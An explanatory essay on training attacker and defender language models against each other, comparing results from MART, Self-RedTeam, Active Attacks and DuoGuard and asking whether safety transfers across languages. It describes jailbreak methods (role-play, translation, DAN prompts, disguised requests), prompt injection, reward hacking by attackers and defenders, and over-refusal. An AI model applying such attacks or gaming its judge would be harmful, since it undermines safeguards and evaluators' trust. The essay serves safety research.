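# Training attacker and defender language models against each other, and whether the resulting safety carries across languages

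## Adversarial training, attacking models and the language gap

Adversarial training is a method for making machine learning models harder to fool. Developers look for inputs on which a model fails, then train the model on those inputs so that the same trick stops working. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the most concerning failure is helping someone do something dangerous or illegal. A second language model, the attacker, can learn to write inputs that make the first model, the defender, fail. Training the two against each other while both learn is known as self-play.

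Researchers hope that self-play, which trains a defender against an attacker that keeps changing, will prepare it for attacks nobody has written down yet. Language complicates this because most safety training data is in English, while people talk to chatbots in many other languages.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

A chat model is first trained to predict the next word of a text, and at that stage it may continue a request for harmful instructions as readily as a request for a recipe. Developers usually change this in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to imitate example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a training mix with only about 5% refusals is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own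 answers, a scoring model rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely.

Refusals learned this way can be brittle. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests for the same information about igniting firework material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 fully answered the one worded like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to the product of a safety score and a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1, so an unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little. A recent model may therefore give a partial, harmless answer where an older one refused, and a test that counts only refusals would not count that answer as safe.

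A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to provide help that its developers trained it to refuse. Common types include role-play, writing the request in a cipher, and translating it into another language. In prompt injection, a related attack, someone plants text in a web page or document so that a model reading it will ignore its original instructions.

Developers also put other models around the chat model. A guardrail classifier is a usually small model that labels text as safe or unsafe, so that the operator can block a request before it reaches the chat model or an answer before it reaches the user. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, sorts jailbreak defences by where they act: on the prompt, on the model through training, or on the whole system through guard models and monitoring. The defender in self-play can be the chat model or the guardrail classifier.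 When it is a classifier, the attacker is usually called the generator. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers increasingly combine these layers and use adversarial training on almost all leading models, yet attackers still succeed at a high rate.

### What the scores measure

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of test cases, in which the defender fails. A judge checks each request and response to decide whether the defender failed, and returns a 1 or a 0. The judge can be a person, a word-matching script or another language model.

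An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the responses are judged. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight kinds of jailbreak against three small open models. One attack translated requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani. Its success rate was 96.0%, the highest of the eight, when a script checked only for refusal phrases, but 2.7%, the lowest, when a language model also scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The team read the 50 final responses selected from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor harmful help.

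The number of tries also affects the measured success rate. Many studies count a test case as a success for the attacker if any one of several attempts works. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of working, the chance that at least one of $K$ works is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p$ at 1%, at least one of 90 attempts works about 60% of the time, though the attack is no better. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2, a 2023 model, each of 50 harmful requests 100 times with no jailbreak, and their language-model judge still rated at least one response as successful for half of the requests.

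Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and the judge measures it accurately. They liken careless comparisons to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. This is a good reason to distrust rankings that take their numbers from different papers.

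For guardrail classifiers the usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe texts that the classifier flags). Suppose a test set holds 100 unsafe texts among many safe ones, and the classifier flags 120 texts, 80 of them correctly. Precision is 80/120, or 0.67, and recall is 80/100, or 0.80. F1 is their harmonic mean:

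$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.67 \times 0.80}{0.67 + 0.80} \approx 0.73$$

A chat model can reach an attack success rate of zero by refusing everything, so careful studies also report over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The informative tests are harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

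The standard definition comes from work on images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an example, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. $S$ is the set of changes that the attacker may make. The inner maximisation searches $S$ for the change that gives the highest loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to minimise this worst-case loss, averaged over examples. In practice, training alternates between attacking the current model and updating it on the changed examples the attack finds.

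If the worst loss over $S$ is small for an example, no change in $S$ fools the model on it. This guarantee doesn't cover changes outside $S$. For images, Mądry and colleagues let the attacker shift every pixel by a small amount, and their best network for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried.

Text has no such natural small step, so someone has to choose what $S$ contains. A harmless question might be "How do I get red wine out of a white shirt?"

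| Allowed change | A member of the set |
|---|---|
| Word swaps | "How do I get red wine out of a white blouse?" |
| Paraphrase | "I spilled merlot on my good white shirt. Can I save it?" |
| Translation | "Comment enlever du vin rouge d'une chemise blanche ?" |

If four words in a sentence have five acceptable substitutes each, word swaps give 6⁴ = 1,296 versions, counting the original. A computer can try them all, but nobody can list every paraphrase. Translation adds versions that may share no words with the original, and allowing both paraphrase and translation gives every paraphrase in every language.

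Another method takes less compute because it doesn't search for attacks. Developers add altered copies of examples to the training data and keep the original labels. A copy may have a few words swapped, or it may be a paraphrase or translation. The copies stay the same as the model changes, whereas adversarial training searches for inputs that the current model handles badly. Both methods are limited by the kinds of changes that developers choose. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), adversarial training strengthens a model against the types of attack used in training. This doesn't establish how the model responds to other types.

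The definition fits chat models even less well. A classifier should keep the same label when the wording changes, but a chat model should avoid harmful output whatever the input, so in principle $S$ contains every possible prompt. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) adds that a chat model has no single label to protect, because it produces its answer piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before.

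A common workaround is to attack the numbers the model uses to represent words, instead of the words themselves. The inner search adjusts those numbers until a harmful answer becomes likely, and the update then makes that answer less likely and a refusal more likely. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that this finds weaknesses close to the training prompts, but that those prompts are a small, fixed sample of what people might write. Models that withstand elaborate attack strings can therefore still fail when someone puts the request in the past tense or in another language. The paper's method uses another language model to generate 1,000 new prompts for each harmful behaviour, then trains on the 16 most effective.

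### Language models as attackers

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues used one language model to attack another. The attacking model wrote half a million questions for a chatbot from the AI company DeepMind, and a classifier checked the replies for offensive content. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of the questions, or 3.7%.

Perez and colleagues then trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each offensive reply it drew from the chatbot. Its success rate rose above 40%, but its questions became repetitive: 78% contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Penalizing the attacker for drifting too far from its original way of writing made its questions more varied but less successful. The researchers did not fix any of the failures in these experiments,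 but they suggested training the attacker and the chatbot jointly, so that each failure would be found and fixed in turn.

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, trained an attacker and a defender model against each other in alternating rounds. The attacker wrote variations on prompts that had worked in the previous round. The defender answered them, and scoring models rated each answer for safety and helpfulness. The team then trained the attacker on prompts that drew unsafe answers and the defender on answers that were both safe and helpful. On prompts kept out of training, a baseline without this training gave unsafe answers 31.4% of the time, compared with 4.8% for the defender after four rounds.

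That is a cut of 84.7%, but the safety scorer that produced the figure had also selected the training data. Human annotators measured a smaller drop, from 17.2% to 8.0%. Some of the measured gain may have come from the defender learning to produce answers the scorer rated as safe, a risk that Ge and colleagues raised themselves, although humans and scorer broadly agreed on which models were safer. The attacker's new prompts succeeded about 30% of the time in round one, 32% in round two, 20% in round three and 10% in round four, when the team stopped because too few useful examples remained.

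### The loop, and where it might settle

Current systems mostly keep this structure but update more often. One pass looks like this:

1. The attacker receives a seed prompt, an existing harmful or harmless request.
2. It rewrites the seed, disguising a harmful request or making a harmless one look suspicious.
3. The defender responds.
4. The judge scores the exchange.
5. Training updates both models from that score, and the next pass begins.

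The harmless seeds are there because a defender trained only on harmful requests could win by refusing everything. The attacker and defender can be separate models, or one model can play both roles, as in Self-RedTeam, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*.

Game theory describes where such a loop might end up. A game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains, the other loses. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*), so neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In the invented game below, the numbers are the defender's payoffs, and the attacker receives the negative of each. The defender can't yet tell the two kinds of request apart.

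| | Defender refuses | Defender answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker sends a disguised harmful request | +1 | −3 |
| Attacker sends a harmless request that looks harmful | −1 | +1 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable, so in equilibrium both players must randomize. If the defender always refuses, the attacker does best by sending harmless requests. The defender should then answer, but if it always answers, the attacker should switch to harmful requests. If the defender refuses with probability $p$, its average payoff is $4p-3$ against harmful requests and $1-2p$ against harmless ones. These are equal at $p = 2/3$, where the defender averages −1/3 whatever the attacker does. By the same arithmetic, the attacker sends harmful requests a third of the time.

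This is an equilibrium, but the defender still answers one harmful request in three. If training teaches it to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, it can refuse the first kind, answer the second and earn +1 every time. That is a different game with a much better equilibrium, so it matters a great deal which strategies the two models can learn.

In two-player zero-sum games, the Nash equilibrium coincides with the minimax solution, in which each player does as well as possible against the strongest opponent. This connects the game to adversarial training, except that the attacker model now performs the inner search and $S$ becomes whatever that attacker can learn to write.

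### The language gap

Researchers call a language high-resource if there is plenty of text in it for training models, as with English or Chinese, and low-resource if there is little, as with Yoruba or Javanese. The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much text there is, since Javanese has tens of millions of speakers.

Safety data is scarcer and more unevenly distributed across languages than text in general, because people have to write or label it. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) reports that the human preference data used in reinforcement learning comes mostly from a few high-resource languages. Data on toxic language is similarly uneven. One widely used collection has about 160,000 labelled English comments for training and uses six other languages only for testing. Attack-and-repair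 work has also favoured English. For MART, Ge and colleagues drew on a public set of general conversations and kept only the English responses.

Dan and colleagues warn that machine translation, an apparently easy fix for the language gap, can add, exaggerate or hide toxicity. Harm also depends on the community, since an insult in one may be an ordinary or reclaimed word in another. People also mix languages within a sentence or write one language in another's script, which can weaken both refusals and classifiers.

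As a result, models more often give unsafe answers to harmful requests in lower-resource languages, a pattern that the first multilingual jailbreak studies reported in 2023. Safety training in one language does sometimes change behaviour in another, which researchers call cross-lingual transfer, but how well this works varies by language.

Researchers disagree about whether self-play gives a defender robustness that no fixed set of training examples could, or mostly teaches it to beat the particular opponent it trained with. They also disagree about whether safety learned in one language carries over to others, or whether developers have to train for it in each.

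## The case that a co-trained attacker supplies what fixed data cannot

People who favour self-play usually start from the limits of a fixed list of attacks. A model can do well on a list of any length by learning the patterns its attacks share, but people trying to break the model can change their approach. Natasha Jaques, in the talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, argues that attacking a static model turns up the same few exploits repeatedly and leaves the model open to whatever users think of next. Jaques is a senior author of the Self-RedTeam paper, which gives the most detailed version of the argument.

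An attacking model can also change a question's framing and structure, which goes further than swapping words or paraphrasing. It could turn the question about red wine on a white shirt into a line in a play, the third item of a quiz, or a request to correct somebody else's bad advice. It could change the topic too, unless its developers prevent that. The same reasoning applies to guardrail classifiers such as DuoGuard, which trains against a generator in several languages.

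Co-training also rewards the attacker for changing its attacks as the defender improves. Suppose a role-play attack works on 60% of tries and a false claim of expertise works on 20%. An attacker trained against a fixed defender will learn to use role-play almost every time. If the defender is also learning, it will get a lot of practice against role-play. Once role-play works only 5% of the time, the false claim of expertise is four times as likely to work, so training pushes the attacker towards it and the defender has to learn to resist that as well.

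Jaques expects this process to "eventually cover the entire space of attacks". That claim is much stronger than the incentive argument supports, because removing the reward for an old attack gives the attacker an incentive to change, but it may not find anything new. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and Minnich, 2026), which updated an attacker and a defender in alternation, reports that GRPO tends to make the attacks less diverse during training. GRPO is a common reinforcement learning method that scores each output against others written for the same prompt.

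Several other projects use similar reasoning. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also uses one model for both roles, so that training doesn't depend on a fixed outside adversary. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains the attacker and defender together in a non-zero-sum game, and *GPT-Red* (2026) trains one attacker against a varied set of defenders.

### How Self-RedTeam plays a round

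Self-RedTeam uses the loop described earlier, with one language model in both roles under different instructions. Liu and colleagues took 26,000 seed prompts, half harmful and half harmless, from WildJailbreak, a public collection of synthetic requests. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, and the rest go straight to the defender so that it also trains on unaltered requests.

Each player reasons before writing its public text, and the opponent never sees that reasoning. A separate model, WildGuard, then judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.

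The players receive four kinds of reward:

- Harm: the defender gains if its response is harmless and loses if it is harmful. The attacker gets the opposite.
- Refusal: the defender gains for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses for doing the reverse. The attacker again gets the opposite.
- Format: each player gains for keeping its private reasoning separate from its public text, and loses otherwise.
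- Faithfulness: the attacker gains if the judge gives the rewritten prompt the same label, harmful or harmless, as the seed. It loses if the label changes.

To illustrate how these rewards combine, suppose the harm reward is 2 and the others are 1. The harmful seed asks for help with a fraud, and the attacker presents it as research for a novel. The harmless seed asks how to kill a computer process, and the attacker wraps it in sinister language. Both players follow the format, and each rewrite keeps its seed's label.

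| Seed | Defender's response | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | −2 − 1 + 1 + 1 = −1 |
| Harmful | Helps with the fraud | −2 − 1 + 1 = −2 | 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5 |
| Harmful | Answers harmlessly without refusing | 2 − 1 + 1 = 2 | −2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 1 |
| Harmless | Answers | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | −2 − 1 + 1 + 1 = −1 |
| Harmless | Refuses | 2 − 1 + 1 = 2 | −2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 1 |

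The defender gets the highest reward by refusing the fraud request and answering the computing question. A safe partial answer to the fraud request gets a lower reward than a refusal, so this reward favours the older approach of refusing over the safe completions that OpenAI trained into GPT-5.

The attacker can still earn more by cheating. If it turns the harmless seed into a harmful prompt and gets harmful help, it earns 2 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 3, more than the 1 it gets for provoking a needless refusal. Something like this seems to have happened when Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender. The attacker kept winning, but its faithfulness to the seeds fell to about 50%.

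After a batch of rounds, training works out how much better or worse each output did than usual. For a player $P$ (attacker or defender), the quantity is

$$\hat{A}_P = \frac{A_P - \mathrm{mean}(A_P)}{\mathrm{std}(A_P)}$$

where $A_P$ is the player's reward minus a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Training makes outputs with a positive $\hat{A}_P$ more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely.

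Liu and colleagues compute the mean and standard deviation separately for each role, and report that this was particularly important for good performance. The worked example suggests why. Late in training the defender usually wins, so its typical reward is 4 and the attacker's is −1. An attack that provokes a needless refusal earns 1, which is better than the attacker usually does. But the average over both roles is above 1, so if the rewards were pooled, that attack would count as below average and training would discourage it. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves that, in a more extreme case where training scores the same output in both roles of a zero-sum game and pools the scores, the learning signal from the game cancels to exactly zero.

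Training on the game alone damaged ordinary conversation. One Llama model's answers on a chat benchmark shrank to about a quarter of their earlier length. Liu and colleagues therefore added supervised fine-tuning on 30,000 harmless prompts, with answers that the starting model had written. Each update combines the loss from the game with the fine-tuning loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is small when the model $\pi_\theta$ gives a high probability to the stored answer $y$ for prompt $x$.

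Using one model as both attacker and defender avoids holding a second one in memory. Without the added fine-tuning, self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training only the defender, or roughly two to three hours on four graphics processors.

### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues support the method with a theorem about where the game could end. Let $r(a,d)$ be the judge's score, between −1 and 1, for the defender's response $d$ to prompt $a$. Training rewards the defender for a high score and the attacker for a low one. An unsafe response scores −1, a safe response scores at least 0, and a refusal scores exactly 0 because it is safe but unhelpful.

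Theorem 1 is that if the players reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the players are at an equilibrium, but the defender would respond unsafely to some prompt $a_0$.
2. The attacker could send $a_0$ every time and hold the defender to −1. At equilibrium the attacker can't do better by switching, so the defender's average score must already be −1.
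3. The defender could refuse everything and score 0. It would therefore gain by switching, so this wasn't an equilibrium.

The guarantee covers prompts the attacker never sends at equilibrium, because the attacker could always switch to them. It doesn't require the defender to be useful. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) shows that always refusing can also be an equilibrium strategy.

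The proof assumes that the defender has one fixed response to each prompt, but chat models usually sample, so their responses to the same prompt can vary. For such models, the proof shows only that the average score on every prompt is at least 0.

Equilibrium still rules out unsafe responses to prompts that the attacker sends, since the defender could raise its score by refusing instead. But unsafe responses to prompts that the attacker never sends can remain, because they don't affect the defender's score. Suppose a safe, helpful answer to a question about medicine doses would score +1 and a dangerous one −1. A defender that gave each half the time would average 0. If the attacker was already holding the defender to 0 with other prompts, it would gain nothing by asking this question, so the pair could still be at equilibrium. More generally, if the best safe answer to a prompt scores $s$,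 up to $s/(1+s)$ of the responses to it could be unsafe.

The gap closes for any prompt where no safe response scores above 0, because any chance of an unsafe response then pulls the average below 0. It would also close under subgame perfect equilibrium, a stricter kind in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, even those the attacker never sends.

Real training will at best come close to an equilibrium. If neither player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching strategies, the same steps show that the average score on any prompt is at least $-2\varepsilon$. On a harmful prompt where the best safe score is 0, up to a fraction $2\varepsilon$ of the responses could be unsafe. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01 that is 2%, which gives about an even chance of at least one unsafe response in 35 independent attempts.

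The rewards used in training also differ from those in the theorem. Refusing a harmful prompt earns the harm reward plus the refusal reward, instead of 0, and refusing a harmless one earns the harm reward minus the refusal reward. The proof still works if the harm reward is larger than the refusal reward, as in the worked example, because every harmful response then scores below 0 and every refusal scores above 0. If the two rewards are equal, a harmful answer to a harmless prompt scores 0, and the proof's contradiction no longer arises for harmless prompts.

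In an appendix, Liu and colleagues treat the format and faithfulness rewards, which are not part of a zero-sum game, as rules about which strategies the players may use. The theorem holds for a game with such rules, but only against attackers who obey them. Training enforces the rules through penalties, and it matches the theorem exactly only as the weight on those penalties goes to infinity. With a large finite weight, the solution is close to an equilibrium of the game with rules. This account does not cover the fine-tuning loss, because that loss is not part of either player's reward.

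Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium. It also relies on the judge's verdict to define safety, so a harmful response counts as safe if the judge mistakenly rates it safe. The theorem gives a reason to think the game rewards the right behaviour, but little evidence of how safe any particular trained model is.

### Whether the attacks become more varied

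Liu and colleagues tested the incentive argument by comparing self-play with attacker-only training, in which the attacker learns but the defender stays fixed. They measured variety with sentence embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. They report that the self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse by this measure. The attacker-only model kept producing attacks based on a few ideas, such as disinformation campaigns, even when its seeds were about something else.

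They also compared tactics by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sort about 250 attacks from each attacker using a published list of 35 tactics. The attacker-only model put the request inside a detailed context in 86.3% of its attacks. The self-play attacker's most common tactic, playing down the request with milder wording, accounted for 29.8%.

The paper summarizes this spread with entropy. If tactic $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the attacks, then

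$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and $2^H$ is the number of equally common tactics that would give the same spread. It was 4.6 for self-play and 1.9 for attacker-only training.

This is fairly good evidence that a learning defender keeps the attacker from settling on a single tactic. The evidence for open-ended exploration is much weaker. Five tactics made up about 99% of the self-play attacks, so most of the 35 listed tactics hardly appeared. The self-play attacker's embedding diversity was also only 4.1% higher than that of the same model before any training, so much of the 17.8% gap between the self-play and attacker-only models probably comes from the attacker-only model becoming less diverse.

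Liu and colleagues report another sign of novelty. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. Under the starting model, the trained attackers' prompts had a perplexity of 20 to 25, against a baseline of 8.6, so the attackers had clearly moved away from how that model writes. But odd phrasing also raises perplexity, so this result doesn't show whether the attackers found new strategies or phrased old ones oddly.

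Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, also found that attacks could look diverse by embedding distance while concentrating on a few kinds of harm. One attacker produced several differently worded requests for help finding where somebody lives. Yun and colleagues suggest labelling each attack by harm category and measuring how often two attacks fall into different categories. The 17.8% figure and the list of tactics don't measure this variety of harms.

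In Self-RedTeam, the kinds of harm come mostly from the seed prompts. The attacker's instructions tell it to stay on topic, but the faithfulness reward depends only on whether the prompt keeps its harmful or harmless label, so the attacker can make large changes. For example, it rewrote a harmless question about what led to the rise of the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia to ask which prophecy had triggered the civil war. The rewrite kept the harmless label but added a false premise, which a paraphrase wouldn't normally do.

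A rewritten seed is still, formally, an altered copy that keeps its label. But the attacker can change more than ordinary perturbation does, and it chooses changes based on what works against the current defender. I expect this to help most with unfamiliar framings of familiar harms. If the seeds omit a kind of harm entirely, nothing in the reward leads the attacker to look for it.

Sharing weights can also weaken the attacker. When Liu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attacker refused to write 25.3% of its attacks, apparently because its own safety training carried over into the role. The Qwen attackers refused at most about 0.1%. La Malfa and colleagues argue that sharing weights reduces the pressure on the defender more generally.

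### How much safer the defenders became

Liu and colleagues trained five small open models from 2024: three Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a copy of that Llama model with its refusal behaviour removed. As a control, they trained defenders by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts, with no attacker. They tested the trained models on 14 benchmarks, and their main finding is that safety improved by up to 95%.

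A gain of that size is easiest on tests that the model already rarely failed. On plain harmful requests from the WildGuardTest benchmark, for example, the attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 6.3% to 0.3%, a cut of 95%. Disguised requests were harder. The table gives attack success rates on two sets of them for four of the models. "Control" and "self-play" both include the added fine-tuning.

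| Model | WildJailbreak: before | Control | Self-play | DAN: before | Control | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% | 51.7% | 32.8% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% | 39.0% | 21.4% | 22.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% | 54.0% | 23.0% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals removed | 99.1% | 43.2% | 24.0% | 93.7% | 45.2% | 39.6% |

Self-play beat the control on WildJailbreak for all four models, by 4.5 to 19.2 percentage points. Self-play did no better than the control for three of the four on DAN, a set of "do anything now" prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules. WildJailbreak also supplied the seeds for training, although the disguised test prompts come from a different part of the collection. So the clearest advantage over the control appears on the test closest to the training data. Across these two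 tests and the disguised requests in two others, self-play cut attack success by 33% to 76% from each model's starting rate.

Without the added fine-tuning, self-play often did better on safety. The attack success rate on DAN fell to 5.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 12.4% for the matching control. But the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, fell from 33.4% to 20.7%. With the fine-tuning, it was 34.9%.

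The control is a weak test of whether fixed data is enough. Liu and colleagues describe it as training on static attacks, but from their account of the data, these defenders appear to have trained on the undisguised seeds. If so, the comparison shows that training on disguised requests helps with disguised requests, but not that the attacker has to keep learning. A fairer test would be to train a second defender on a large, varied, fixed set of disguised attacks.

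Liu and colleagues compared self-play with two existing defences that don't use an attacking language model. Latent adversarial training attacks a model's internal numbers, much like the workaround described earlier, and circuit breakers train a model to disrupt its internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. On Llama-3.1-8B, circuit breakers reduced attack success on DAN to 5.0%, compared with 21.3% for self-play with fine-tuning, and kept chat quality slightly higher than before training. Self-play did better on WildJailbreak, where attacks succeeded 19.2% of the time, compared with 31.2% for circuit breakers. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, circuit breakers made almost no difference, while self-play still helped.

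Latent adversarial training gave lower attack success than self-play with fine-tuning on all the disguised tests, for both models. But the Llama model it produced answered only 0.4% of the harmless questions in XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, while the Llama model trained by self-play with fine-tuning answered 94.8%.

Over-refusal was a problem for self-play too when Liu and colleagues left out the private reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B then complied with only 52.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless but suspicious-looking requests, compared with 85.2% with private reasoning and 93.6% with both private reasoning and fine-tuning. The version without reasoning had the lowest attack success rate on WildJailbreak, 2.4%, but this is less impressive given that it refused almost half of the harmless requests.

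Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, moved by less than half a percentage point for all five models, but scores on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions such as a word limit, fell by between 6 and 15 points. The controls lost about as much, so the game probably did not cause the drop. Still, Jaques's summary that capabilities did not degrade and sometimes improved is too generous.

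### Finding attacks without seed prompts

Yun and colleagues tested the incentive argument with an attacker that writes prompts from scratch instead of rewriting seeds. A classifier rewards the attacker when the defender's response is harmful. Periodically, the researchers fine-tune the defender to refuse the attacks found so far, then reset the attacker to its original weights so that it doesn't keep producing the kinds of attack that used to work. The defender's training removes the reward for those attacks, so the new attacker has to find different ones.

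The comparison was the same attack method run against a defender that never changed. The method was based on GFlowNet training, which is meant to sample many kinds of successful prompt instead of only the single best one. Even so, the attacker facing a fixed defender tended to stay with a few easy kinds of harm. When the defender was trained too, the diversity of attacks rose over about five rounds of defender training and then levelled off. The extra training added only about 6% to the running time.

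The researchers then tested each set of attacks against a defender trained on the other set. The adaptive attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time, and the ordinary attacks 0.07%. Yun and colleagues describe this as a gain of more than 400 times, which is confusing because the two rates come from different attackers facing different defenders. Still, the large asymmetry suggests that the adaptive attacks covered nearly everything the ordinary ones did, along with a good deal that the ordinary ones missed.

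Yun and colleagues also took 1,024 prompts from an attacker trained against a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and used them to fine-tune nine other models, the largest with 70 billion. Those models withstood 97% to 99% of the test attacks, compared with 56% to almost 100% when the prompts came from the ordinary version. The test attacks all came from methods in the same study, and the classifier that scored them also supplied the attackers' training reward, so these figures may not hold for other kinds of attack.

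All nine models learned from a fixed list of prompts rather than by playing against an attacker. Advocates of self-play consider such lists inadequate, but this one was better because an attacker had compiled it against a defender that kept changing. This supports self-play as a way of finding attacks, but also suggests that a defender can get much of the benefit later by training on the saved prompts.

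## The case for playing the game in several languages

Self-play can run in any language that both models handle. An attacker that writes French can attack in French, and the failures it finds become French training data. This is useful because labelled safety data is scarce outside English. A developer with a million labelled English examples could have a generator write counterparts in other languages and give each one the label of the English original, so nobody would have to label the new texts by hand.

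Machine translation also produces labelled text cheaply, but a trained generator might do better because it can write about things that speakers of a language actually ask, instead of translating English examples. Developers can also keep only the texts that the classifier mislabels, which focuses training on the languages where it does worst. For example, if the classifier mislabels 5% of French texts and 30% of Spanish texts, generating equal numbers in each language yields six Spanish training examples for every French one.

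### An early attacker that mixed its languages

*A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2024) showed that a generator may not stay in the language it starts with. The targets were ordinary text classifiers that judge whether a product review or tweet is positive or negative. The researchers trained a multilingual paraphrasing model to lower the target's confidence in the correct label. The training objective also rewarded the attacker for preserving the meaning, keeping to the original language and staying close to its earlier way of writing. A separate language-detection model supplied the language score.

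Without that score, the attacker put foreign words into its attacks. In one German review, it replaced the word for "helps" with the Spanish "ayuda". In a French review, it attached a German word to a French one. Training that rewards an attacker for confusing a classifier does not discourage mixing languages if mixing them works.

With few queries to the target, the trained attacker did much better than two word-substitution attacks that Roth and colleagues had adapted to several languages. In many cases at least one of those attacks overtook it, but only after 512 queries or more. All three did worst in Arabic, the only non-European language of the five tested. The researchers suggest this is because the underlying models had seen too little Arabic text.

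A review that switches language halfway through is arguably an unfair test for a sentiment classifier. But people do write that way, so a safety classifier has to handle such text, and the drift toward it could be a useful discovery. However, Roth and colleagues never updated the target, so their attacker had a fixed opponent.

### How DuoGuard builds its training data

Yihe Deng, Yu Yang and colleagues released DuoGuard, a guardrail classifier with half a billion parameters, in February 2025, and a later version of the paper appeared under a new title at AISTATS 2026, a conference on AI and statistics. They trained both the classifier and a generator sixteen times as large. The generator started as an "uncensored" variant of Llama 3.1, since a model that refuses to write harmful text can't supply examples of it.

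One round works as follows:

1. The generator receives a seed prompt, its label (safe or unsafe) and a target language.
2. It writes eight candidate prompts in that language.
3. Filters discard unsuitable candidates.
4. The current classifier labels the rest. The ones it gets wrong join the training data, with the seed's label.
5. The researchers retrain the classifier from scratch on all the data collected so far.
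6. They train the generator to write more candidates like those that fooled the classifier.

The generator's instructions are to write a new prompt on the same subject, of similar length and complexity, that suits speakers of the target language. This leaves more freedom than translation does. For example, if the seed is the harmless question of how to kill a computer process and the target language is Spanish, the generator might ask how to kill a process that "se ha quedado colgado" (has frozen), though "colgado" can also mean "hanged". If the classifier flags three of the eight candidates as unsafe, those three enter the training data as safe Spanish examples.

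Like the attacker in Self-RedTeam, the generator could cheat, for example by turning a harmful seed into a harmless Spanish question that still carries the label "unsafe". To prevent this, the generator's original version rates each candidate's harmfulness from 1 to 5. Candidates from safe seeds must score 2 or less, and candidates from unsafe seeds 3 or more. Other filters remove refusals and candidates whose length differs from the seed's by more than 200 characters. Unlike the detector of Roth and colleagues, none of these filters checks the language.

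The generator started as the same model that rates its examples, so if that model misreads an expression, it may both write a bad example and approve it. The risk is probably greater in languages the model knows less well.

For step 6, Deng and colleagues use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one preferred to the other. Here the preferred candidate $\tilde{x}_w$ fooled the classifier and kept its label according to the rating. The other, $\tilde{x}_l$, usually kept its label but didn't fool the classifier. The loss for a pair is

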